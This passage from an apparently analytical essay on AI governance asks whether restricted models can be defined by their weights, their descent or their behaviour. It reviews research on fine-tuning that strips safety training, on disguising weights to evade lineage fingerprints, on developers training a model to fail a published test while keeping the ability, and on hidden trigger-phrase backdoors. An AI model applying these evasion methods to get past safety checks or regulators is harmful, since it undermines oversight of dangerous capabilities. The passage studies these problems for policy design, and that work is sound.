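A rule could go further and require the important weights or directions to stay exactly as they are. Yang and colleagues came close to testing this when they reversed their penalty, so that it discouraged movement along the alignment direction and left everything else free. Strengthening this penalty barely changed how harmful the fine-tuned models were. Yang and colleagues also tried to block the harmful direction, which they estimated from harmful data. This helped, but training still produced unsafe behaviour through other directions. With 10% harmful examples, unsafe answers fell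 from an average of 14.8% to 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for the full method.

A more extreme case comes from Gröger and colleagues, whose constant vectors matched LoRA on average with every original weight frozen.

In the toy network, a behaviour can disappear even when the weights that produce it are frozen. At x = 10, the network's whole output of 20 comes from the first unit, 2·ReLU(x). Suppose a rule freezes all three of that unit's weights. Fine-tuning can still change the second unit's weights from (−1, 1, 3) to (1, 0, −2), so that it computes −2·ReLU(x). The two units then cancel and f(10) becomes 0, but inspecting the frozen weights would not reveal the change.

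In a large layer, a small change to the unfrozen weights can make up for freezing the rest. The earlier unit with 4,096 inputs of size 1 needed a weight change of only about 0.016 to raise its output by 1. If we freeze 90% of its weights, about 410 remain free. Their inputs form a vector of length 20.2, so the smallest change that works grows to 1/20.2, or about 0.05, which is only about three times as large as before.

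Choosing which weights to freeze improves this somewhat. If the frozen weights receive 99% of the input's squared length, the smallest change becomes ten times as large. But this calculation covers only one layer, and weights in other layers can contribute too. An importance score measures how much the current model relies on a weight, not what the remaining weights could do after more training.

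### Splitting a model into components

Individual weights and singular directions may be the wrong units for locating a behaviour. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better ones by writing a model's weights as a sum of components that each do one job. For example, if a layer multiplies its first input by 2 and its second by 3, its weight matrix is the sum of one component for each input. For the input (5, 0), the second component has no effect, so deleting or halving it would not change the output.

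The components of a good decomposition must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the model should need as few as possible for any one input. It must also be possible to delete any combination of the unneeded components without changing the output. Otherwise, two components that cancel each other would both look unnecessary, because deleting both changes nothing, even though deleting only one does.

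The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made every component as large as the whole model, so a hundred components took as much memory as a hundred models. It also used gradients to estimate which components mattered, which is often inaccurate. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large components with rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict which pieces matter. Training shrinks the others by random amounts and penalises any resulting change in the model's output. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended it to transformers and found some interpretable pieces in GPT-2-small.

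*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes all of a language model except the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. The method uses random deletions and also searches for the combination of deletions that does the most damage. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Qwen2.5-7B. Its 24 decomposed matrices split into about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needs around 205 of them at each token.

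Many of the pieces have recognisable jobs. One pair in an attention layer detects the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also changed which emoticons the model predicts by hand-editing a single piece. Such pieces are much closer to what a restriction would need than a list of singular directions, because someone writing a rule could name a piece and describe what it does.

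The decomposition is still rough. With only the pieces judged important for each token, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. Removing the pieces judged unimportant can also do harm. After a 20-step search for the worst combination of deletions, the output differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40. For comparison, Scherlis and Belrose counted two models as behaving alike only if the divergence was below 0.01. In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team nevertheless called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about.

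Rare behaviours are a particular difficulty for safety. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as active if its average importance, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above one in a million. A piece that is essential at only one token in two million, perhaps because it responds to an unusual trigger phrase, would not count as active. They suggest decomposing a model on a chosen subset of data, which could reveal such a piece, but only if somebody already knows which data to choose.

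Even a perfect decomposition would describe only the model it came from. A rule that protects or bans a named piece has the same problem as freezing, because further training can build a new piece that does the same job or cancels the old one. The pieces could still be very useful to a developer checking an update. Bushnaq and colleagues propose describing a weight change as a strengthening or weakening of known pieces, plus a remainder that those pieces cannot account for. A large remainder would mean that the update had added something new, which earlier tests of the model might not cover.

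## Can a restriction follow a model's descent instead of its weight values?

More training can rebuild or cancel any component named in a rule, but it can't change which model the training started from. So a rule could cover every model descended from a particular one, whatever its current weight values. Existing laws and licences are closer to this approach than to restricting a region of weight space.

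### How existing rules identify a model

In January 2025 BIS, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes the entry as covering the "parameters" of any such model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". That total includes later training such as fine-tuning (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

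4E091 restricted weights but identified them by the amount of computation used to train them. It would normally still have covered a fine-tuned copy of a covered model, because the original's training counted towards the total. It would not have covered a distilled student that took less computation to train. An inspector can't read the total from a file of weights, so enforcement would have depended on training records. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before that period ended, so it was never enforced.

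The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 identified models by name instead. Harvard Law Review quotes its letter as requiring a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing access for everyone. Miller reports that after the department lifted the directive, Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 with additional cybersecurity safeguards.

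Restricting a model by name works well when one company hosts it and knows exactly what it is running. It works less well for weights outside the company's control, because the name alone isn't enough to tell whether a fine-tuned or merged copy of Fable 5 is still Fable 5.

The European Commission faced a similar question under the EU's AI Act, which places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold does not measure how much the model changes. The 26-byte update that improved Qwen's mathematics and the short fine-tuning run on harmful examples that made Qwen unsafe would both fall far below it.

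Licences for open-weight models tend to define derivatives by origin. In Google's terms for its Gemma 3 models, for example, derivatives include modified versions of Gemma. They also include any model trained to perform like Gemma by transferring patterns from its weights or outputs, so the definition covers distillation.

These rules identify models by name, computation or origin, without referring to any weight values. Someone has to establish a model's identity on those grounds separately.

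### Who says what a model descends from?

The person who uploads a model is usually the one who states which model it descends from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that Hugging Face hosts about 2.9 million model repositories and that its field for naming a base model is optional and unverified. More than 60% of the models have no documented parent.

Disputes over descent are also hard to settle from a similarity score alone. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer, and the two models' results had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied that its model derived from Qwen. As Bin Adil and Aamir point out, people argued about the figure for days until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A test of descent therefore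 needs to establish how similar unrelated models would be by chance.

It also has to cope with symmetries such as reordered units.

### Matching the units of two networks

One way to deal with reordering is to match each unit of one network to the corresponding unit of the other. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) does this in two main ways. The first pairs units that respond similarly to the same data. The second uses no data and chooses the reordering that brings the two networks' weights as close together as possible.

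The six-weight network shows how the second method works. Its units have the weights (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 3). Suppose someone fine-tunes the 2 to 2.1 and swaps the units, giving (−1, 1, 3) and (1, 0, 2.1). For each way of pairing the original units with the new ones, the method multiplies corresponding weights and adds up the products. Keeping the listed order gives 5 + 5.3 = 10.3, and swapping the units back gives 5.2 + 11 = 16.2. The method chooses the larger total, so it swaps them back. This raises the cosine between the original and new weight lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, from 0.64 to 0.9998.

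With one hidden layer, a standard algorithm finds the best pairing quickly. With several, the right order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, and Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best pairing across all layers is computationally intractable in general. They instead improve the pairing one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to a few minutes.

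A good match doesn't prove descent, however. Ainsworth and colleagues matched the units of two independently trained image classifiers and could then average the weights in any proportion without raising the loss above that of the originals. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the conjecture behind this work, that most trained networks for a task lie in one common basin once their units are in a suitable order. To the extent that this is true, a shared basin is weak evidence that one network came from the other.

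### Comparing what the symmetries leave unchanged

Another way to deal with symmetries is to compare only quantities they leave unchanged. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) first used the plain cosine between two models' full lists of weights. Ten models that other teams had made from LLaMA-7B, some with long further training in Chinese, had cosines above 0.99 with the original. Four models of the same size trained from scratch had cosines of 0.015 or less.

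Reordering the units would ruin this comparison, so Zeng and colleagues replaced the raw weights with products such as

X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ,

where the rows of X are the vectors that represent 4,096 chosen tokens. The query-key symmetry cancels in the middle, and a reordering of the vectors' dimensions cancels against X. They build similar products from the value and output matrices and from the feed-forward layers. They choose rare tokens because later training changes those least.

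LLaMA's descendants still scored between 0.91 and 0.9995 on these products, while the unrelated models scored at most 0.032. HuRef also converts the products into a picture of a dog, with similar dogs for related models, so a company can publish evidence of its model's ancestry without publishing the weights.

### A test with a known false-alarm rate

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate how likely a given similarity would be if two models had started from separate random weights. The calculation is possible because of the permutation symmetry that causes trouble elsewhere. Before training, the units of a layer are interchangeable, and ordinary training treats them alike. If two models are independent, unit 17 of one is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 of the other than to resemble any other unit in that layer. In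 a fine-tuned copy, unit 17 still recognisably resembles unit 17 of the original.

The test takes the same layer from both models and calculates the cosine similarity between the input weights of each unit in one model and those of each unit in the other. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity and checks how closely that pairing follows the original unit numbering.

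Suppose the layer has five units, and the best pairing matches units 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 of the first model with units 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 of the second. The test measures agreement with the Spearman rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between the two numbers in each pair. Two pairs are off by one, so Σd² = 2 and r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five units have 120 possible orders, and only five of these agree with the numbering at least this well: the perfect order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. If the models were independent, every order would be equally likely, so the chance of such good agreement is 5/120, or 0.042. This chance is the p-value.

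If the best pairing were 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 instead, Σd² would be 26 and r would be −0.3. About three-quarters of all orders give an r at least this high, so this would be no evidence of a connection.

The test then combines the layers' p-values, so two layers at 0.042 each give a joint p-value of 0.013. Real models provide far more evidence. A feed-forward layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 units, so even a weak correlation of 0.1 in a single layer has a p-value below 10⁻²⁴.

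Zhu and colleagues proved that these p-values are exact when one of the two models comes from ordinary training, regardless of how the other was made. A regulator who flags pairs with p-values below one in a million will therefore wrongly flag, on average, one in a million independent pairs. A developer can also test a suspicious model against its own without trusting the suspicious model's maker.

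The researchers ran the test on all 210 pairs from 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic to represent. The related models included Llemma, which started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. As a harder check on false alarms, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data, with different random starting weights and data order. At four points in training, the p-values for this pair were between 0.1 and 0.8, as they should be for independent models.

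### What happens when someone reorders the units?

The exact guarantee covers false alarms but not missed descendants. Shuffling a copy's units destroys the numbering the test relies on, so a shuffled copy looks independent.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that does not use the numbering. Each unit in a SwiGLU layer has gate weights and up weights, which must move together when the units are reordered. The test pairs the units of two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two pairings match. If someone reversed the order of our five units, both pairings would be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, so they would still match each other even though the numbering had changed. For independent models, the pairings should match only by chance.

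This test again flagged all 69 related pairs, and its results on the 141 independent pairs were distributed roughly like true p-values. But nobody has proved that they are, so the false-alarm rate is now an estimate.

The second test can also compare layers of different sizes, so it can be used on pruned models. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which reduced each feed-forward layer from 14,336 units to 8,192. Zhu and colleagues used the test to identify which of the larger model's layers the smaller model's layers came from, and which units Meta had probably kept.

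They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B shares some layers with Mistral-7B but not others. A descent rule would therefore need to define how much a model must inherit to count as a descendant. The tests also cannot distinguish a parent from a child, or either from a sibling, so a model flagged as related to a restricted one may share an unrestricted ancestor with it. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to separate some of these cases by distinguishing models that share a base from models that merely belong to the same series.

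Tong et al. report in *SeedPrints* that a model's random starting weights leave a trace that lasts through all later training. This is useful for tracing a model, but a test of descent has little to do with behaviour, because two models could start from the same random weights, learn from entirely different data, and still count as related.

### How often do the tests miss a descendant?

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of tests after heavy modification. Its method first matches the dimensions of two models' token vectors, using the vocabulary the models share. It then compares their query and key matrices with a similarity score that rotation and rescaling do not affect. Comparing two models this way takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

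They tested it on 60 pairs of a base model and its descendant, ten for each kind of modification, and on 90 unrelated pairs. The table gives the share of descendants each method detected with its threshold set to allow at most 1% false alarms, which effectively means no false alarms among the 90 unrelated pairs. "Upcycling" expands a model by using copies of its layers as parallel specialists.

| Modification | AWM | HuRef | Comparing internal activations |
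|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Adding images, video or audio | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Upcycling | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Pruning | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Long further pre-training | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| All 60 pairs | 100% | 87% | 30% |

The activation method did badly because it often gave pairs of unrelated models high scores, some above 95 out of 100. A threshold high enough to exclude those pairs also misses many real descendants.

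AWM's perfect record rests on only ten models per row. A method that missed one pruned model in five would still get ten out of ten about 11% of the time. The margins also vary a lot. Zeng and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each descendant's score lay from the average for unrelated pairs. With AWM, typical fine-tuned models were about 355 away, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama that Meta pruned from its 8-billion model was only 12 away. HuRef's score for that same model was 0.3 away, which is no evidence of descent.

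Merged models pose a different problem because they have several parents. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, the study of refusal vectors, ranked the right family first for all 76 derivatives it tested, including merges, although merges had the smallest margin. It chose among only six families, so its perfect score doesn't measure how often the method would assign a family to a model descended from none of the six.

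Bin Adil and Aamir go further and estimate how much each parent contributed. Suppose a base model has the weights (10, 10), and two fine-tuned versions have (10.1, 10) and (10, 10.2). Someone merges them into (10.06, 10.08). Subtracting the base leaves (0.06, 0.08), which is 0.6 times the first version's change plus 0.4 times the second's. Subtracting the base matters because the models' full weights are almost identical, and the useful information is in the small differences.

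Monarch-7B's creator published the proportions of the three models merged into it as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It reads only a sample of each model's weights, about 100 to 300 megabytes, but it needs a list of possible parents. In a test on a descendant of Monarch whose real parent was missing from the list, the method gave a grandparent a weight of 0.44. Even when the method is correct, somebody has to decide whether a model that is one-tenth Fable 5 legally counts as its descendant.

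On ordinary descendants, modelDNA identified the correct parent for all 13 models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The 13 exclude SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA returned "no match" for it because the tool can't yet align models of different depths. The modelDNA paper reports this as a known limitation, but someone using the tool to enforce a descent rule would miss this descendant.

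### Deliberate disguise

Nearly all of these tests used models whose makers were not trying to hide anything. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that rewriting the weights without changing the function can defeat three of their four kinds of evidence, and that published attacks have defeated fingerprints previously thought robust. Zhu and colleagues found transformations that get past HuRef but not their own second test. They also concede that they can't list every transformation that preserves a model's output. The lack of such a list also prevents a complete standard form.

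A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ leaves no reasonable doubt that two models are related, but a p-value of 0.5, though typical of independent models, could also come from a well-disguised copy.

### Models that behave alike without common descent

A test of descent would miss a distilled copy even if no disguise could defeat the test. Zhu and colleagues define two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that examines weights can detect distillation.

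However, a six-weight student that imitated our toy network perfectly would end up with weights indistinguishable from those of a disguised copy, because any six-weight network that computes exactly the same function has to be one of the toy network's symmetric copies. Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced single feed-forward layers of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with new layers trained from scratch to imitate the originals. Their second test still connected every replacement layer to Llama 2.

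But a student trained on a teacher's text imitates only the teacher's final output, and only approximately, so its units need not correspond to the teacher's.

A rule based on descent can trace a distilled model to a different model from the one that taught it. DeepSeek trained its distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the answers of a much stronger DeepSeek model, so the weights descend from Qwen while much of the new behaviour comes from DeepSeek. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a distilled Qwen among the models that a fingerprint should trace back to Qwen. A ban on descendants of the DeepSeek teacher would miss such a model unless, like Gemma's terms, it also covered training on outputs. Proving a violation would then require evidence other than weights, such as records of queries to the teacher.

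Governments can also try to prevent distillation by restricting access to the teacher model. A Harvard Law Review essay expects the Commerce Department to defend its June directive partly by arguing that users who can query a model can extract its abilities. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. The essay finds the legal argument weak because export rules do not treat giving a foreign national a compiled program as exporting its source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct that code.

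A descent rule also misses similar models that a rival trains independently. Similar outputs are poor evidence of descent. Zhu and colleagues measured how much other models' outputs differed from Llama 2's, and Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, differed more than two independently trained models did.

### Descendants that have lost the behaviour

The opposite error is to restrict a harmless descendant. AWM identified a finance model and a Korean one as descendants of Llama 2, with similarity scores of 99.9 and 96.8 out of 100. If a regulator banned Llama 2's descendants because of a dangerous ability, the ban would cover both models, whether or not they still had that ability.

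In an extreme example from *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B while pushing its weights away from their original direction, to test whether the model would keep its abilities. When the cosine similarity between the new and original weights had fallen to 0.78, the model's average score on eight standard tests had dropped from 61% to 34%, which they describe as random guessing. Unrelated models have a cosine similarity of 0.015 or less, so the plain cosine would still correctly identify this nearly useless model as a descendant of LLaMA.

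A rule could exempt descendants that no longer have the dangerous ability. The developer would then have to show that the ability is gone, and a regulator would have to decide which requests to test, how to score the answers, and what score is low enough. The model's ancestry doesn't help with any of those decisions.

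## What would a behaviour-based definition have to specify?

Choices about tests, scoring and cut-offs are what define a behaviour region. Let B be a behaviour score, which assigns a number to every function, and let τ be a threshold. The behaviour region is

R = {θ : B(f_θ) ≥ τ},

the set of all weight settings whose function scores at least τ.

Symmetries cause problems for hashes and balls but not for R. Two settings that compute the same function have the same score, so R contains both or neither. This makes R a union of whole orbits. For the six-weight network, let B be the output at x = 10 and let τ be 15. The original θ, its swapped copy and the copy rescaled by 100 all score 20, so all three are in R. Changing θ's first output weight from 2 to −1 lowers the score to −10, so the new setting is outside R, even though it is closer to θ than the swapped copy is. R also includes equivalent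 copies that nobody knows how to construct, because it is defined without reference to symmetries.

The difficulty now lies in B. For a language model, B usually has the form

B(f_θ) = average of s(x, y) over inputs x drawn from D.

Here D is a distribution of inputs, y is the model's output when run on x in a fixed way, and s is a function that grades that output, say from 0 to 1. R is a definite set only once D, the way of running the model, and s are all fixed.

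### Architectures, inputs, scores and thresholds

One specification produces a separate region in each architecture's weight space. Since B depends only on the function, a rule could cover every architecture, but the same test would have to work for very different models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' knowledge of dangerous biology with questions in English. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read only amino acid sequences, so one of its tests measured how well a model predicted hidden parts of viral proteins. A rule on dangerous biological ability would need both kinds of test, and there is no obvious way to convert a threshold for one into a threshold for the other.

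The inputs have to be ones that a model can't handle well without the ability in question. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Guessing among the four options scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They made one version of the test by dropping every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

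A model's score also depends on how often each input occurs in D. If a model writes exploit code only after a secret phrase, and D almost never includes that phrase, the model's average score is close to zero and it lies outside R. Scoring the model by its worst output across all inputs would put it in R, but nobody can run a model on every input.

The score also has to measure the danger that the restriction is meant to prevent. WMDP-Bio tests fairly harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge, not whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to biological risk. A region based on such a score could contain harmless models and leave out dangerous ones.

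Experimenters often set the threshold τ at the score of a comparison model that has no safeguards. A regulator may have no such model, and the threshold depends on which model is used. For example, Maiwald and colleagues count a model with 8 million parameters as having recovered an ability when it matches an unfiltered model of the same size, which is much weaker than an unfiltered model with 3 billion parameters. *Representation Noising* (2024), a paper on harmful fine-tuning, lets the defender choose the threshold. Somebody has to judge how much ability is too much, because the weights don't determine it.

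### How the model is run

O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on filtered data with models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on dangerous text. The circuit-breaking models scored lower when each question listed all four options, but the filtered models scored lower, at about chance, when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The question format therefore affects which safeguard appears to keep a model further from R.

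The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, but the circuit-breaking models still did badly. The same weights could therefore lie outside R when the model has no search tool and inside R when it has one.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Suppose a rule covers models that solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks, so τ = 0.5, and a model has a 5% chance of solving each task in one attempt. If the examiner allows one attempt per task, B is 0.05 and the model is far outside R. If the examiner allows 20 attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them works, B is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, and the model is inside R. Both choices are reasonable, because a user might ask only once, while an attacker who can automatically check whether the code works can keep trying.

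The score for one attempt doesn't determine the score for 20. If the model has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average for one attempt is still 5%. With 20 attempts it scores ½ × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 44%, which puts it outside R again.

### Models that cheap training would bring inside

Even a carefully specified R is too narrow for models whose weights are public, because it describes each model as released, and anyone who downloads the weights can train them further. Refusal training offers little protection, since users can undo it with little further training, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A rule for open-weight models therefore needs a larger region that also covers models a little training away from R.

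Let C(θ) be the lowest cost at which anyone can turn θ into a member of R. The enlarged region is

R_c = {θ : C(θ) ≤ c}.

When c = 0, R_c is R itself, and raising c can only add models. Once c reaches the cost of training a dangerous model of the same architecture from scratch, R_c is the whole weight space, because an attacker could discard the existing weights and start again. A useful c has to be well below that cost.

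*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong resistance. A model has weak resistance if an attacker needs at least a certain number of training steps to make it harmful, which places it outside R_c for small budgets. It has strong resistance if no amount of training is enough, which places it outside R_c for every budget. Strong resistance is impossible if attackers can change all the weights and some setting of those weights is dangerous.

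An attacker's effort can be measured in training steps, tokens, computation or money, and it depends on which training procedures the attacker can use. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the number of updates that the fastest procedure in a stated family needs to bring the model's expected loss on the target data below a limit. A successful attack shows that a model is in R_c, but a failed one does not show that the model is outside, because experiments can try only some of these procedures.

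### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to raise this cost by preventing models from learning the dangerous material. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For a third, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase so that harmless ones could stay. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

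The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about related biology for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining did. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

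Maiwald and colleagues interpret the result as meaning that up to 10,000 steps recover the lost performance, and they estimate that the computation would cost under $100. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues note that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. So with a budget of $1,000, whether R_c includes the filtered model may depend on whether the attacker can download the text or has to pay experts to write it. For proteins, most of the relevant data is already public.

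Fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Adding false information about biology to the training data did not clearly improve the protection.

Filtering also seems to work better against knowledge than against tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers' explanation is that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a willingness to help with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge. If B measures willingness, filtering may barely change how much fine-tuning it takes to reach R.

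### How the cost varies with the method and the size of the model

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They compared this with RMU, an "unlearning" method that disrupts a trained model's internal representation of a topic. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical performance after token filtering as after RMU. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as after RMU.

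Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results for models with about a billion parameters were:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed |
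|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 |

Let R be the set of models that predict medical papers at least as well as the unfiltered model. The figures in this table show how R_c grows with the budget. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, R_c contains only the unfiltered model. At 200,000, it also contains the document-filtered models with and without RMU, and at 1 million, the token-filtered model. At 2.1 million, it contains all five. Suppression raised the number of tokens needed about twentyfold compared with document filtering alone, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

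The effect of model size is less clear. As models grew from 113 million to a billion parameters, the number of tokens needed rose from 390,000 to 2.09 million with suppression, but fell from 130,000 to 100,000 with document filtering alone.

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger filtered protein models needed more compute to recover the ability to predict viral proteins. Recovery took less than 0.04 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 35 million parameters and between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs at 3 billion. Part of the increase is because larger models do more arithmetic per token, but these larger models also needed more tokens. Even so, the most expensive recovery cost under $80.

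Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less relearning as a share of their pretraining. But they trained their larger models on more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same amount, so the two groups' shares are not directly comparable. The largest model in any of these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, so the results are a weak basis for predicting how much relearning a frontier model would need.

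### Equivalent weights can have different costs

R is a union of orbits, but R_c may not be, because two weight settings that compute the same function can learn at different speeds. Suppose a network should output 1 for x = 1 but outputs 0.25. Two versions of it, 0.5·ReLU(0.5x) and 0.05·ReLU(5x), compute the same function. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size 0.02, raises the first version's output to 0.258 and the second's to 0.625. The second version's large input weight makes its output very sensitive to the output weight, so the step changes that weight much more.

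Rosati and colleagues applied this effect to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Using the query-key symmetry, they multiplied the query matrices by a number α and divided the key matrices by α, then fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. Without rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training data and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. With α = 8, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance was an artefact of how the weights represented the function.

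That claim is stronger than these figures support. On data held out from training, rescaling raised the filtered model from 45.3% to 54.0%, while the unfiltered model reached 60.0%, so about 40% of the gap between the two models remained. The experiment used three runs per model, plain gradient descent and far fewer steps than the original attack. A fair comparison would also give each model whichever scale makes it learn fastest.

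The experiment shows that the number of training steps at the released scale is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Rosati and colleagues could make the unfiltered model look resistant by setting α to 1/24, which increased the typical number of steps to reach 60% training accuracy from 125 to 225. An attacker could undo the rescaling with one pass over the weights. An evaluator should therefore use the least effort required across all the equivalent versions an attacker can easily reach. If attackers can reach every version without effort, R_c is again a union of orbits.

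Removing knowledge from a model can't by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. Suppose the task is to return x, which is either 1 or −1, and the model outputs a·x with a = 0. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer, yet one gradient step of size 1 changes a to 1 and solves the task. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attack in practice, but a guarantee would also need assumptions about how the model learns.

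### Can developers know beforehand whether they comply?

Under a ban on "any model that leads to a catastrophe", developers cannot know whether they are complying until the catastrophe happens, and by then enforcement is too late. Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem because inspectors can measure materials, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, before anyone builds a weapon.

Tests before release can supply the boundary that a behaviour region may also seem to lack, since it concerns what models do. If B is a score on a specified test, a developer can measure it before publishing the weights. For R_c, the rule could also name the attack, for example 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a particular set of documents, with a stated range of learning rates and weight scales.

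This works only if the rule judges models by the named attack. Someone may later find a cheaper attack, which would show that an approved model had been in R_c from the start. A rule based on the true minimum cost would cover that model, but its developer could not have known that it was covered. A rule that gives developers legal certainty will therefore approve some models that turn out to be easier to modify than the test suggested.

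A precise line is also easier to evade, because a developer could train a model to fail the published questions without removing the underlying ability. Keeping the questions secret would make this harder, and developers could still find out whether a model complies if the regulator tested it on request before release.

Deciding what the test should prohibit is harder. O'Brien and colleagues warn that attempts to draw this boundary usually leave grey areas, because the same knowledge can have both harmful and legitimate uses. They avoided the problem by adopting an existing benchmark. There is also little established practice to copy. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

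## Can a region of weights be computed from a specification?

Even when everyone agrees on a test, rerunning it after every update takes a lot of work. It would be easier to compute a region of acceptable weights once and then only check that each update stays inside it. Some regulators already want assurance before an update is made. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, lets makers of medical devices plan model updates in advance if they can first show that the updates will be safe.

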